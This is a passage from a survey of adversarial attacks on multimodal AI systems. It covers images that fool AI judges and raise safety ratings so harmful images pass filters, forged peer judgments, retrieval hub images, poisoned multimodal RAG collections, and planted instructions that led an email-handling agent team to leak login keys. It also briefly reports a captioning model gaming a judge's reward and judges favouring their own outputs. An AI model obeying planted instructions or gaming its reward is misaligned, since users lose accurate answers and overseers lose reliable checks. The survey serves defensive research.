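MGSIA takes its questions from VQAScore and DSG, so the large gains on those two aren't surprising. The gains on Qwen's direct ratings are better evidence that the attack works across different kinds of judge.

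Blurring the images changed LLaVA's direct ratings by less than one point, while it lowered Qwen's by 7 to 12 points. LLaVA's ratings look robust, possibly because they depend very little on what is in the image.

Overlaid text affected ratings much less here than on FRAME, changing every direct rating by less than one point. The two results are compatible because these images mostly matched their texts already, which left less room for scores to rise, and because Wang and colleagues made the text translucent.

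The attack also raised safety ratings. With a short safety prompt, Qwen's average rating for 750 unsafe images rose from 27.9 to 83.3, where 100 means safe. An attacker could use this to get a harmful image past an automatic filter.

Without the judge's weights, the attack worked well only on related models. Images optimised on the 7B Qwen model raised the 32B version's scores by 3.6 to 11.4 points. They also raised the safety score of LLaVA-Reward, an evaluator trained from Qwen, from 34.8 to 61.7. On GPT-5, the gains were 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 points. Random noise alone raised one of Qwen's ratings by 0.8 points, so the GPT-5 gains are very weak evidence of transfer, although Wang and colleagues count them as a success.

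They also tried cleaning the images before judging them. For VQAScore with Qwen, the attack had raised the average score from 75.4 to 89.0. Random cropping brought it down to 79.9, and denoising with an image generator brought it down to 79.3. When they changed the attack to anticipate some of these defences, the average after cropping rose to 87.8. They don't report an adaptive attack against denoising, so denoising may also turn out to be less effective than it looks.

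### Training and checking the judge

Another defence is to train the judge on answers with false visual details. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, made two bad versions of each correct answer, one with a changed visual detail and one that also had faulty reasoning. They trained a judge to rank the correct answer first and the version with both faults last.

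Before this training, the judge failed to rank the correct answer above one with a changed detail in 23.5% of cases. In 14.1% of all cases, it made this mistake even though it could answer a direct question about the image correctly. Training lowered the total error rate to 14.3%. The test used the same kind of altered answer as the training, so other kinds of errors may be harder for the judge to catch.

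Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, also found that a false statement presented as another judge's opinion overturned 35.4% of correct verdicts on the larger of two datasets. The attacker needs access to the system that passes opinions between judges, which is a much stronger assumption than control of an image or a caption.

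Shu's defence first collects each judge's opinion independently, then discards any quoted statement that contradicts the majority of the others. It blocked 84.9% of the false statements, but it can't help when most of the judges share the same error.

### Judges as caption metrics

FRAME and RobustMLLMJudge rated images, and their attacks altered those images. On a normal captioning benchmark, the images are fixed and the developer submits only captions, so these attacks don't apply directly. They matter more on a website where a seller uploads both the photo and its caption. The seller could write the caption on the photo to raise the caption's score, and text in a photo can also change what a captioning model writes. VQAScore performs the same calculation whether it is used to rate the image or the caption, so the attacks probably also work when captions are rated, but neither study tested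 this.

In the studies of informativeness and explanations, judges rated text, which is closer to caption scoring. A caption with invented details is much like an informative wrong answer. But captions don't usually argue for their own accuracy, so the exact figures for explanations probably don't carry over. More directly, *CapRL* reports that a captioning model trained on a judge's scores learned to write long passages unrelated to the image.

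A metric doesn't need a prompted judge to correlate highly with human ratings. On five of six sets of human ratings, Gomes and colleagues' BEiTScore correlated more strongly than EXPERT, a metric based on a language model fine-tuned to evaluate captions. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (2025) raises speed and neutrality as problems with metrics based on language models. Lee and colleagues' results support the concern about neutrality, since judges tended to give higher scores to their own responses.

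A multimodal judge is still a better choice than CLIPScore for comparing captioning models that nobody has tuned to raise that judge's scores. Before using a judge as a training reward, or to decide whether an attack on a captioning model succeeded, researchers should test it on pairs where the false caption is more detailed than the true one. They should report those results separately from overall accuracy, which can be much higher. GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.5% on all pairs but 26.3% on pairs where the better answer was less informative.

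## Attacks on image-text retrieval rankings

A retrieval model's score depends on the other images and captions in the collection. In COCO, most of the wrong captions describe a different photo, so a model rarely has to choose between two captions that differ by one word. When researchers add such captions, Recall@1 often falls by a quarter or more. An attacker who adds a single optimised image can do more damage, because that image can rank first for most searches.

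### Near-copies in the collection

Park, Um and colleagues, in *RoCOCO*, built a stress test by adding an altered copy of every caption and every image to the COCO test set. Each altered caption has one wrong noun. To choose which noun to replace, they deleted each one in turn and measured

influence = 1 − cosine similarity(caption, caption without the word).

Deleting a word with low influence barely changes the caption's vector, so replacing it may not change the ranking much either. The attack replaced the noun that most often had the lowest influence when measured with four models. The new words came from the same category as the old one, a different category or a large general vocabulary. In another version, the new words were threatening, so "umbrella" might become "gun".

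They propose reporting two extra numbers with Recall@1. The drop rate is the loss divided by the clean score, so a fall from 81.9% to 64.5% is a drop rate of 17.4/81.9, or 21%. False Recall@1 is the share of queries for which one of the added wrong items comes first. These are the image-to-text results with random replacement words:

| Model | Clean Recall@1 | With altered captions | Drop rate | False Recall@1 |
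|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, fine-tuned on COCO | 81.9% | 64.5% | 21% | 23.7% |
| BLIP, not fine-tuned | 70.5% | 35.3% | 50% | 54.6% |
| VSE∞ | 66.1% | 37.5% | 43% | 46.1% |
| CLIP, large | 56.0% | 39.9% | 29% | 34.0% |
| VSRN | 52.7% | 42.2% | 20% | 22.1% |

A model that completely ignored the changed word would pick the altered copy about half the time, a drop rate of about 50%. BLIP without fine-tuning does no better. It falls from second place in the table to last, while VSRN, an older model, rises from last to second.

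The test is slightly unfair to the models used to choose the nouns, and these included versions of all four families in the table. But this probably explains only part of the drop. In a separate test, Park and colleagues deleted nouns without replacing them. Fine-tuned BLIP scored 59.3% when they deleted the noun with the lowest influence and 65.5% when they deleted a random one, both far below 81.9%. Larger changes were easier to detect. Fine-tuned BLIP lost only 1.4 points when they replaced five random words in each caption.

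The image half of the test blends each photo with a faint unrelated one. When the blend was 90% original and 10% unrelated photo, fine-tuned BLIP's text-to-image Recall@1 fell from 64.3% to 40.7%. Ranking a blended photo first is a less serious error than ranking a caption about a gun first, because the blended photo still shows what the query describes. The error matters more if someone hides an unwanted picture inside a harmless one.

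### Typos and shuffled words

Users also make mistakes in their queries. In *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval* (2025), Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues tested four encoders with 13 changes to the captions, including typos, synonyms, irrelevant true statements and several kinds of shuffling. They added up Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10, so a perfect model would score 300. The table shows how much this total fell in text-to-image search on COCO, as a percentage of the clean total.

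| Change to the query | ALIGN | AltCLIP | CLIP | GroupViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant statement | 3% | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| Synonyms | 6% | 7% | 19% | 8% |
| Typos | 11% | 12% | 27% | 18% |
| All words shuffled | 26% | 23% | 55% | 21% |

The figures for CLIP look unreliable. Its total was 41.2 with all words shuffled but 26.1 when words moved only within groups of three, a much milder change. Its clean Recall@1 was also just 16%, compared with 30% for a small CLIP model in RoCOCO. The figures for the other three models are more believable, with typos lowering their totals by roughly a tenth to a fifth.

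Hendriksen and colleagues recommend testing models on both short and detailed captions. Adding detail to the captions raised Recall@1 by an average of 16% in text-to-image search and 6% in image-to-text search. On COCO, it also made the models less sensitive to most of the changes. In an earlier version of the study, *Assessing Brittleness of Image-Text Retrieval Benchmarks from Vision-Language Models Perspective* (2024), Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues call for datasets in which researchers can adjust the level of detail.

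They also propose a score that gives partial credit for near misses. The correct item gets a relevance of 1, and any other item gets its cosine similarity to the query. The score is the sum of each item's relevance divided by log₂(rank + 1). This is a poor choice for testing attacks, because an image optimised for high similarity would also get partial credit. Even without an attack, CLIP scored higher than ALIGN on COCO (1.66 against 1.60), although ALIGN ranked the right image first more often (23% against 16%).

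### Attacks on matching pairs

In most research on deliberate attacks, the attacker takes an image and its correct caption and tries to make the model rate them as less similar. The attacker usually changes the pixels within a small limit and replaces one word of the caption. Co-Attack (2022) coordinates the two changes but works with one image-caption pair at a time. It works well against the model used to create the attack but much less well against other models.

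Lu, Wang and colleagues, in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, found a reason for this in 2023. An image has several correct captions, and moving it away from one can leave it close to another. Among Co-Attack's successes against a model called ALBEF, 50.5% failed against a similar model, TCL, for this reason. Their own method, SGA, uses all the captions:

1. Change one word in each matching caption to lower its similarity to the image.
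2. Perturb the image to lower its similarity to all the altered captions, at several image sizes.
3. Change the caption again to lower its similarity to the perturbed image.

This reduced the share of such failures from 50.5% to 28.9%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, point out that only the order of the captions matters, so lowering an image's similarity to the right ones isn't enough if its similarity to wrong ones falls too. Their attack also raises the image's similarity to captions of other images. They compared it with the older methods on Flickr30k, with a budget of 2/255 and one changed word. The table gives success rates for image-to-text search, counting an attack as successful if the correct item is no longer ranked first.

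| Model used to create the attack | Target | Co-Attack | SGA | HQA-VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | ALBEF | 77.2% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| ALBEF | TCL | 15.2% | 45.4% | 73.0% |
| ALBEF | CLIP, transformer | 23.6% | 33.4% | 52.2% |
| CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional | 32.5% | 38.8% | 74.1% |
| CLIP, transformer | ALBEF | 10.6% | 13.4% | 25.1% |

Attacks transfer between models much better than they did in 2022, but they still transfer best between related models. The attack success rates apparently leave out queries that the model got wrong before the attack, because one attack on the transformer version of CLIP succeeded 1.1% of the time, while CLIP models of about this size miss more than a tenth of Flickr30k queries without any attack.

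The budget affects the results as much as the method does. In *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-Training Models* (2026), Chen, Zou and colleagues ran SGA with a budget of 8/255. Its success rate from ALBEF to TCL was 89.7%, about twice the rate in the table. They also found that SGA's third step tends to weaken the attack. Their own method omits that step and varies the images more, and its success rate from ALBEF to the transformer version of CLIP was 74.9%. This result doesn't show that their method is better than HQA-VLAttack, which had a quarter of the budget.

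Some attacks don't need a new perturbation for each image. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) trained one pattern of pixel changes that can be applied to any image, and replacement words that can be used in any caption. With pixel changes capped at 12/255, an attack trained on a transformer version of CLIP succeeded against a convolutional one 76.6% of the time in image-to-text search. The rate in the opposite direction was 37.7%, so a result in one direction is a poor guide to the other.

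Much of the success in these studies comes from changing a word. When Liu and colleagues used ALBEF to attack the transformer version of CLIP, changing only the image succeeded 9.0% of the time and changing only a word 29.3%, not far below SGA's 33.4%. In text-to-image search on ALBEF, the reusable attack by Zhang, Bai and Huang succeeded 70.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the word swap alone and 21.2% for the image pattern alone. Their stronger version replaces the most important word in the query, which often turns it into a different query, so a different result may be reasonable.

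The threat model is also odd for a search engine. The attacker alters both the query and the collection, although the query normally comes from someone else. A seller or spammer would gain less from pushing a correct result out of first place than from putting their own image there.

### One image for thousands of searches

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker with that more practical goal, who uploads one image, such as an advert, and wants it to come first in as many searches as possible. In the main experiment, the attacker has the encoder's weights and 100 sample queries, but knows nothing about the other images in the collection. Like the search for hub texts, the attack starts from an average, here of the sample queries' vectors. The attacker then uses PGD, with a budget of 16/255, to raise any chosen image's cosine similarity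 to that average.

Zhang and colleagues added the hub image to the 5,000 images in the COCO test set and used all 25,000 captions as queries. With ImageBind, an encoder for images, text, audio and other inputs, the hub image ranked first for an average of 21,136 queries. The most common natural hub, an ordinary photo that happens to lie close to many queries, ranked first for 102.

One optimised image can rank first so often because it is usually closer to the query than the correct photo is. In ImageBind, a photo and its own caption have an average cosine similarity of 0.311, while the optimised image has a similarity of 0.392 to the queries. The average query vector has a similarity of 0.454 to the individual queries, which is about the most that any single vector could reach.

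The attack worked on all four encoders, with the hub ranking first for between 62.0% and 97.6% of queries. With ImageBind and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the rate was still 62.8%. Using more than 100 sample queries hardly improved the attack, but the kind of query mattered a lot. When the samples were captions of short videos instead of COCO photos, the hub ranked first for 35.8% of queries. The rate fell to 10.6% with descriptions of sounds and 4.8% with text about birds, though 4.8% is still 1,200 searches.

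### Why Recall@10 can miss the attack

The damage is obvious in Recall@1 and almost invisible in Recall@10. These are the results for ImageBind:

| Item | Ranked first | In the first 5 | In the first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct image, clean collection | 48.4% | 72.7% | 81.0% |
| Correct image, hub added | 10.9% | 69.6% | 79.8% |
| Hub image | 85.1% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

One added image can push any other image down by at most one place. If the correct image was 4th, it falls to 5th at worst and still counts towards Recall@5. Only an image that was 5th can drop out. In general, Recall@k after the attack can't be lower than the clean Recall@(k − 1). When k is 1, this gives no guarantee, because Recall@0 is always zero.

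An attack that put an advert at the top of 85% of searches lowered Recall@10 by only 1.2 points. Reporting how often the added image appears would show the attack's effect much more clearly. Zhang and colleagues tested one hub at a time, but an attacker could upload ten, which could fill the first page of results and lower Recall@10 as well.

### The gap between image and text vectors

CLIP and similar encoders place image vectors and text vectors in separate regions of their shared space. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity is 0.292 between two random images and 0.219 between two random texts, but only 0.014 between a random image and a random text. Because of this modality gap, an unusual image could be closer to the texts than any real photo is.

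Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, had already proposed this explanation. They optimised single images to match the titles of ten famous paintings at once. At each step, they improved the image's similarity to whichever title it currently matched worst, so that it couldn't score well by matching only a few. The real paintings had similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 to their own titles. These were the results for the three ways of making the fooling image:

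- **Free optimisation:** Starting from a random image, with no limit on the changes, they reached 0.54 to 0.55 for every title.
- **Limited changes to an existing picture:** PGD reached 0.45 to 0.49, but it needed a larger budget than usual.
- **No access to the weights:** An evolutionary search reached 0.32 to 0.38. It tried about 31 images in each of 18,000 rounds, or more than half a million in total.

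Freiberger and colleagues found that reducing the gap made the fooling images less effective, which is decent evidence that the gap is part of the cause. It can't be the whole cause, because hubs also affect searches that use an image as the query, where there is no gap to exploit. In a collection of 200 bird photos, Zhang and colleagues' hub image ranked first for only 5.5% of image queries with ImageBind, but in the top ten for 87.7%.

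### Hubs for one topic

An image that tops every search is easy to notice, so a seller would probably prefer one that appears only in searches for shoes. Zhang and colleagues made such hubs by averaging only the queries about one topic. They defined a topic either as all queries containing a certain word or as a cluster of queries with similar vectors.

Hubs targeting a single word ranked first for 28.6% of the targeted queries and 0.2% of the full query set. Hubs targeting a cluster ranked first for 100% of the targeted queries and 8.6% of the full set. The cluster hubs are therefore fairly conspicuous, since 8.6% is about 2,150 searches, 21 times as many as for the most common natural hub.

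The 100% figure is also slightly inflated, because Zhang and colleagues apparently tested each hub on the same queries they used to build it. But cluster hubs built from the video captions still ranked first 91.1% of the time on COCO queries, so an attacker who knows roughly what people search for doesn't need their exact words.

*Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to video search. The attacker changes only the uploaded video and targets several queries that suit its content, because a cooking video in the results for a sports query would look suspicious.

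### Attacks without the encoder's weights

Attackers without the encoder's weights can create the hub using other models and hope that it transfers. Zhang and colleagues tried this by creating the hub with three of their four encoders and targeting the remaining one. They also tried a search that submits up to 100,000 inputs to the target encoder and keeps the changes that raise similarity. The table shows how often the hub ranked first on COCO.

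| Target | With the weights | Transfer from three other encoders | 100,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 84.4% | 76.2% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, convolutional | 97.6% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |

The two high transfer rates are less impressive than they look because ImageBind's image encoder comes from the transformer version of OpenCLIP, so the attacker had a model very close to the target. Transfer almost completely failed when the attacker had no closely related model. That may not protect many real systems, since many use one of a few public encoders.

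The search by repeated submission is weak but can still do harm, since 0.7% of 25,000 queries is 175, more than the 102 for the most common natural hub in ImageBind.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked an example image search application published by Pinecone, a vector database company. The application takes an image as the query and uses a version of CLIP that the attacker couldn't access. A hub made with OpenCLIP ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. The share of queries with a correct image in first place hardly changed, falling from 25.4% to 24.5%. The application is realistic, but it held only 200 bird photos, and the hub would have to outrank far more images in a collection of millions.

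### Defences against hubs

Search engineers already have methods for dealing with natural hubs. Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalisation, which compares every image in the collection with a bank of typical queries and lowers the scores of images that are close to too many of them. If an image has similarity s to the user's query and similarities p₁ to p_K to its K closest queries in the bank, its new score is

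exp(βs) / (exp(βp₁) + … + exp(βp_K)),

where β controls the strength of the correction. The system applies it only when the top result also ranks highly for some query in the bank.

As an invented example, let β be 20 and K be 10. A hub has a similarity of 0.39 to the user's query and to all ten bank queries, so its new score is 1/10, or 0.10. The correct photo has a similarity of 0.31 to the user's query but only 0.20 to each of its ten closest bank queries. Its score is exp(6.2)/(10 × exp(4)), or about 0.90, so it now ranks above the hub.

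| Hub | First for targeted queries, no defence | First for targeted queries, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| One word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| One cluster | 100% | 95.3% |

The defence completely removed the general hub from first place and restored Recall@1 for the correct images to 49.7%, slightly above the clean score without the defence. It did very little against hubs for one topic, because few queries in a general bank concern that topic. It even made the cluster hubs harder to notice by cutting the share of all queries for which they came first from 8.6% to 0.1%. Testing a suspicious caption against a few hundred random photos would probably have the same weakness against a hub for one kind of photo.

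The defence can also require a lot of computation. A large site might need millions of queries in its bank, and it has to compare each new upload with them before the image appears in any results. If it does this only once a night, a hub uploaded in the morning can appear in results all day. With a version of the defence that needs less computation, the general hub still ranked first for 3.3% of queries and in the top ten for 45.2%. None of these hubs were designed to evade the defence, and Zhang and colleagues expect that attacks designed to do so would be more successful.

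They also considered changing the images before encoding them, for example by compressing or blurring them. These changes lowered clean Recall@1 by an average of 14.1%. When the attacker applied the same changes while making the hub, the hub still ranked first for 24.6% of queries.

### Newer embedding models

The attacks on matching pairs and the hub experiments used CLIP, ALBEF, ImageBind and similar encoders. None of these studies tested an embedding model built on a multimodal language model, such as Ovis-Embedding, so their success rates may not apply to such models. Transfer between unrelated encoders almost always failed, which suggests that a hub made for CLIP wouldn't work on these models without changes.

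But these newer models still rank items by comparing vectors, which is all the hub attack requires. If a model's weights are public, a researcher could run the attack exactly as Zhang and colleagues did. The main difference would be the extra compute needed to calculate gradients through a much larger network. The modality gap in such a model is also worth measuring, since it may be smaller when a single network processes both images and text.

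## Poisoned collections in systems that answer from retrieved images

In multimodal retrieval-augmented generation (multimodal RAG), a retriever finds the images, captions or document pages in a collection that are closest to a user's question, which may include a photo. A multimodal language model then writes an answer from the top few. An attacker can do harm by poisoning the collection, which means placing malicious items in it, because the user may see only the answer. In a photo search, by contrast, the user can usually see that an advert is irrelevant and ignore it.

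### Two gates

An attack has to pass two gates. The retriever must return the planted item, and the item must then change the answer. The overall attack success rate is

share of questions for which the retriever returns the item × share of those in which the item changes the answer.

Suppose attack A gets its item retrieved for 90% of questions, but the model gives the attacker's answer in only 20% of those cases. For attack B, the figures are 20% and 90%. Both attacks succeed on 18% of questions, but a better retriever could prevent most of attack B's successes and might not reduce attack A's at all. If the owner switches to a model that relies more on retrieved items, attack A's success rate could rise to 90%, while attack B's can't exceed 20%.

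In *FAIRP*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted altered photos of unrelated things in a collection of 481,782 image-text records. The system passed the top three records to the answering model. With a SigLIP retriever that compared only images, a planted photo reached the top three for every question, whether they planted one photo or three. But the attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with one photo and 95.2% with three, probably because a single photo left two genuine records in the top three.

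### False pictures with false text

Attacks succeed most often when the attacker controls both the image and its text. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions about photos from each of two datasets and chose a wrong answer for each. For every question, they planted five image-text pairs whose text supported the wrong answer. The image was either a copy of the user's own photo or a generated picture that matched the false text and was altered by up to 32/255 to make the retriever rank it highly.

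On InfoSeek, a dataset of 481,782 pairs, the copied photos made eight models give the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average, and the models' accuracy fell from 94% to 2%. With the generated pictures, the models gave the attacker's answer 90% of the time. When Liu and colleagues planted similar false pairs without optimising them for retrieval, the attack succeeded only 2% of the time on one of these models.

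The 98% success rate is for an attacker who knows the exact question and photo in advance. The five planted pairs could also fill all three places in the results. When a filter removed exact duplicates, leaving one copied photo per question, the attack on one model succeeded 54% of the time instead of 98%. The reported retrieval rate fell from 100% to 33%, apparently because the planted pair held one of the three places instead of all three. Ju and colleagues count retrieval as successful if at least one planted item is in the top three, so by their measure the rate would still be about 100%.

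Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*, used text questions and tested what they call local and global attacks. A local attack plants one false caption with a matching generated picture for each question. These are the results with LLaVA as the answering model:

| Dataset | Attacker's access | Planted item retrieved | Attacker's answer | Correct answer, clean | Correct answer, attacked |
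|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA | None | 36.0% | 22.4% | 59.2% | 41.6% |
| MMQA | Retriever's weights | 88.8% | 56.8% | 59.2% | 11.2% |
| WebQA | None | 58.1% | 19.4% | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| WebQA | Retriever's weights | 99.8% | 23.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |

On WebQA, the retriever returned the planted item almost every time, but LLaVA gave the attacker's answer to less than a quarter of the questions. One reason is that LLaVA received two items per question, so a genuine one could appear beside the planted one. LLaVA also answered only 26% of the questions correctly before the attack, so the low rate of attacker's answers isn't good evidence of robustness.

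A global attack uses a hub image to disrupt every question at once. With access only to the retriever, Ha and colleagues pushed every correct image out of the WebQA results by planting five items, yet accuracy only fell from 26.0% to 13.4%. With access to the whole system, they planted one image that they had also optimised to make the model reply "sorry". The retriever still found 44.9% of the correct images, but accuracy fell to 0.4%. The second attack would therefore look much milder if measured only by the share of correct images retrieved, even though it reduced accuracy more.

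The paper's headline result, a fall to 0% accuracy, holds for WebQA but not for MMQA, where 1.6% to 23.2% of answers stayed correct under the attack with full access. The results may also be somewhat inflated, because Ha and colleagues apparently optimised the global images on the same questions they used for testing.

### Poisoning with images alone

Many systems write their own captions for new images, which makes it harder to plant false text. When Ju and colleagues adapted earlier attacks to such a system, the success rate was only 2.3%. Three studies from 2026 use attacks that rely on the image alone.

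One of them, *One Pic Is All It Takes* by Shereen and colleagues, attacks systems that search images of document pages. The attacker plants a single altered page meant to rank highly and produce a chosen reply. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack's main version as needing the models' weights and being much less effective on models the attacker can't access. Another version works without the weights but relies on readable text in the page.

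Liang and colleagues' own attack changes what the photo shows. If the question is how many toes a rooster has, the attacker could plant a photo of a rooster with the wrong number of toes. An automatic caption would probably mention the rooster but not its toes, so the caption would still be accurate and a text filter would have little to detect. The attacker needs no access to the system but has to know the question.

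Liang and colleagues report retrieval and answering separately. In a collection of 30,000 COCO photos, three encoders ranked the planted image first for 66.8% to 84.1% of questions. Six answering models that received the planted image directly gave the attacker's answer 68.1% to 73.1% of the time. GPT-5.4's rate was 70.1%, and multiplying it by the retrieval rates predicts an overall success rate of 46.8% to 58.9%. The measured range was 47.2% to 58.5%. Retrieval and answering were therefore almost independent in this test, so someone who changed the retriever could estimate the new overall rate without repeating the whole experiment.

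Across all retrievers and both collections in the study, the overall rate ranged from 40.2% to 65.4%, excluding the 27% of edits that failed an automatic check before planting. The collections contained everyday photos and apparently didn't include the genuine picture for each question, so the planted image had little competition. With a CLIP retriever, the planted image ranked first for 88.7% of questions among 1,000 COCO photos, but for 66.8% among 30,000. The rate could be much lower in a collection of millions.

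Even when a model could answer correctly without any image, the planted photo changed its answer to the attacker's 62.4% of the time. Edits to colours worked best, at 86.9% over all questions, while edits to the layout of a scene worked 53.9% of the time.

The FAIRP attack plants photos that are irrelevant to the question but push useful records out of the results, so it doesn't need false evidence. It is designed to keep the photos' automatic captions accurate, so that each record looks harmless on its own. Across three retrievers and four answering models, the attack succeeded 77.6% of the time on average when the retriever gave images and text equal weight.

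Ju and colleagues count only questions that the model got wrong without retrieval and right with a clean collection. Depending on the models, this left between 35 and 262 of the 1,000 questions. Over all 1,000, the attack lowered average accuracy from 30.4% to about 17.2%, cancelling the benefit of retrieval but leaving the models almost as accurate as they were without it (17.4%).

They also made photos that target a whole topic instead of one question, with an average success rate of 51.6%. Some of these successes may be ordinary instability in the answers. With SigLIP and LLaVA, the attack succeeded on 67 of 193 eligible questions, but accuracy over all 740 questions fell only from 37.3% to 35.3%, a net loss of about 15 correct answers. At least 52 other answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right. A useful control would be to add harmless random photos that reach the top three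 and count how many answers change.

### Planted instructions

A planted text can also contain instructions for the model, such as an order to ignore every other source. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that retrievers normally don't return these texts. In tests on 11 text collections, the retriever never returned an unoptimised malicious text. Adding ten optimised tokens put the malicious text in the top five results for 95.6% of questions on average.

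In a test on COCO with OpenCLIP as the encoder and images as queries, adding a few tokens to a text was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. The method resembles Deguchi and colleagues' search for hub texts, but it targets one query at a time, and the tokens can be attached to any message. An image query can therefore retrieve a planted instruction as well as an irrelevant caption.

The COCO test covered only retrieval. In the text collections, most of the language models followed the planted instruction once the retriever returned it. In a test with a team of AI agents that handled email, a single planted message made GPT-4o send out private login keys in more than 80% of trials. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may resist better.

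### What the attacker needs to know

Most of these attackers know the user's question in advance. This is plausible for common questions about a product, but not for a hospital's next X-ray. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has only a sample of the collection. Yang, Zheng and colleagues planted 40 medical images, each altered to resemble a common type of image in the collection and paired with a subtly false report.

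The effects were much smaller. In one example, the share of queries with a planted item in the top five rose from 0.01% to 5%, and performance across all tasks fell by 8.78% on average. But the answering models were still easy to mislead. On multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays from one dataset, GPT-5's score, rescaled so that guessing gives zero, fell from 81% to about 71% on all questions and to 44% on those for which the retriever returned a planted item. Those questions may also have been harder than average.

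The table compares what each attacker needs.

| Attack | Knows the question | Controls the text | Access to the system | Items planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, copied photo | Yes, and the photo | Yes | None | 5 per question |
| Liu and colleagues, generated picture | Yes, and the photo | Yes | Retriever's weights | 5 per question |
| Ha and colleagues, local | Yes | Yes | None, or retriever's weights | 1 per question |
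| Ha and colleagues, global | Yes | Yes | Retriever's weights, or all weights | 5 or 1 in total |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | No | None | 1 per question |
| Ju and colleagues | Yes, or its topic | No | Weights of the retriever and captioning model | 3 per question or topic |
| Chang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Vectors from the retriever's encoder | 1 per question |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Yes | Sample of the collection, and the encoder's vectors or weights | 40 in total |

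A black-box attacker can still have a lot of access. Chang and colleagues allow theirs to submit up to 150,000 texts to the encoder and see the resulting vectors, which costs as little as $0.21 per question with some commercial encoders. The same attack would be harder against a shop's search box, which returns only a list of products, unless the attacker knows which encoder the shop uses.

Attacks transfer unreliably between encoders here too. FAIRP's photos reached the top three for only 3% of questions with a different retriever. Chang and colleagues found that added tokens usually transferred well within one family of encoders, but tokens made with a small Qwen encoder worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. Tokens made with OpenAI's encoder worked 74% of the time on average across the eight encoders tested.

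Changes to the user's photo have a similar limitation. In *HV-Attack*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on a fine-tuned retriever with a Recall@5 of 74.6%. Two existing attacks lowered it only to 74.2% and 72.7%, while an attack that used the retriever's weights lowered it to 31.8%.

False images of the right subject transfer between encoders much better than unrelated images do. Ha and colleagues' local attacks, optimised for CLIP, still worked on OpenCLIP and SigLIP, while their global image transferred poorly. Any decent encoder will match a false picture of a bird to a question about that bird, whereas getting an unrelated picture retrieved depends on the weaknesses of a particular encoder. Keeping the encoder secret therefore helps against hubs and photos like FAIRP's, but does very little against Vis-Poison or a copied photo.

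### Defences and their cost

Changing what the retriever compares can weaken an attack, but it can also make the system useless for other users. Liu and colleagues tested this on 20 InfoSeek questions, so one question shifts the results by five percentage points.

| What the retriever compares | Accuracy without attack | Attacker's answer, copied photo | Attacker's answer, generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
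| Image and text together | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Image only | 35% | 85% | 60% |
| Text only | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| Image and text separately, then merged | 60% | 85% | 65% |

None of the three alternatives is worth using. Text-only retrieval did best against copied photos, but it lowered accuracy by 80 points when there was no attack.

They also cleaned every image in their other collection with an image generator to remove small perturbations. This cut the success rate of the generated pictures by 66 points but that of the copied photos by only 4, since the copied photos contain no perturbation. Accuracy without an attack fell from 82% to 70%, and cleaning 335,135 images took about 23 hours on four large graphics cards. Removing duplicates takes much less computation, but their filter looked for exact copies, so changing a single pixel would evade it.

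Filters that inspect each new item also missed most of the planted ones. Ha and colleagues set their filters to flag about 5% of legitimate items. A check that the image and caption matched caught none of the planted items, and a combined check for odd text and altered pixels caught 3.2% to 10.4%. The combined check caught at most 4.0% of the items planted in global attacks, a lower rate than for legitimate items. Against Vis-Poison, a forgery detector blocked 3.9% of the images, and a combination of text checks blocked 22.8% of the captions.

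Giving the answering model more images can help if the extra ones are genuine. When Liang and colleagues gave it three images instead of one, with the planted image still in first place, the rate of the attacker's answer fell from 70.6% to 63.1%. An attacker who can plant several images could fill the extra slots, as FAIRP did.

A more promising defence is to reword the question several times, search with each version and combine the results. When Ju and colleagues did this with four versions, FAIRP's average success rate fell from 77.6% to 60.1%. Average accuracy without an attack was 31.2%, slightly above the 30.4% for a single search, so the main drawback is three extra searches per question. They didn't optimise the photos against this defence, and an attacker who did might partly restore the success rate.

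## Captioning models given altered images

An attacker who can't plant anything in a collection may still alter the photo that a captioning model receives. Suppose a seller uploads a photo of a cracked phone to a site that captions photos automatically. In an untargeted attack, the seller only needs the caption to be wrong. In a targeted attack, the seller wants a particular caption, such as "a phone in perfect condition". Untargeted attacks are much easier, and a high success rate for one kind is weak evidence of how well the other would work.

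### Wrong captions and chosen captions

Both attacks use the loss that developers minimise when they train a captioning model. For an image x and a caption made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

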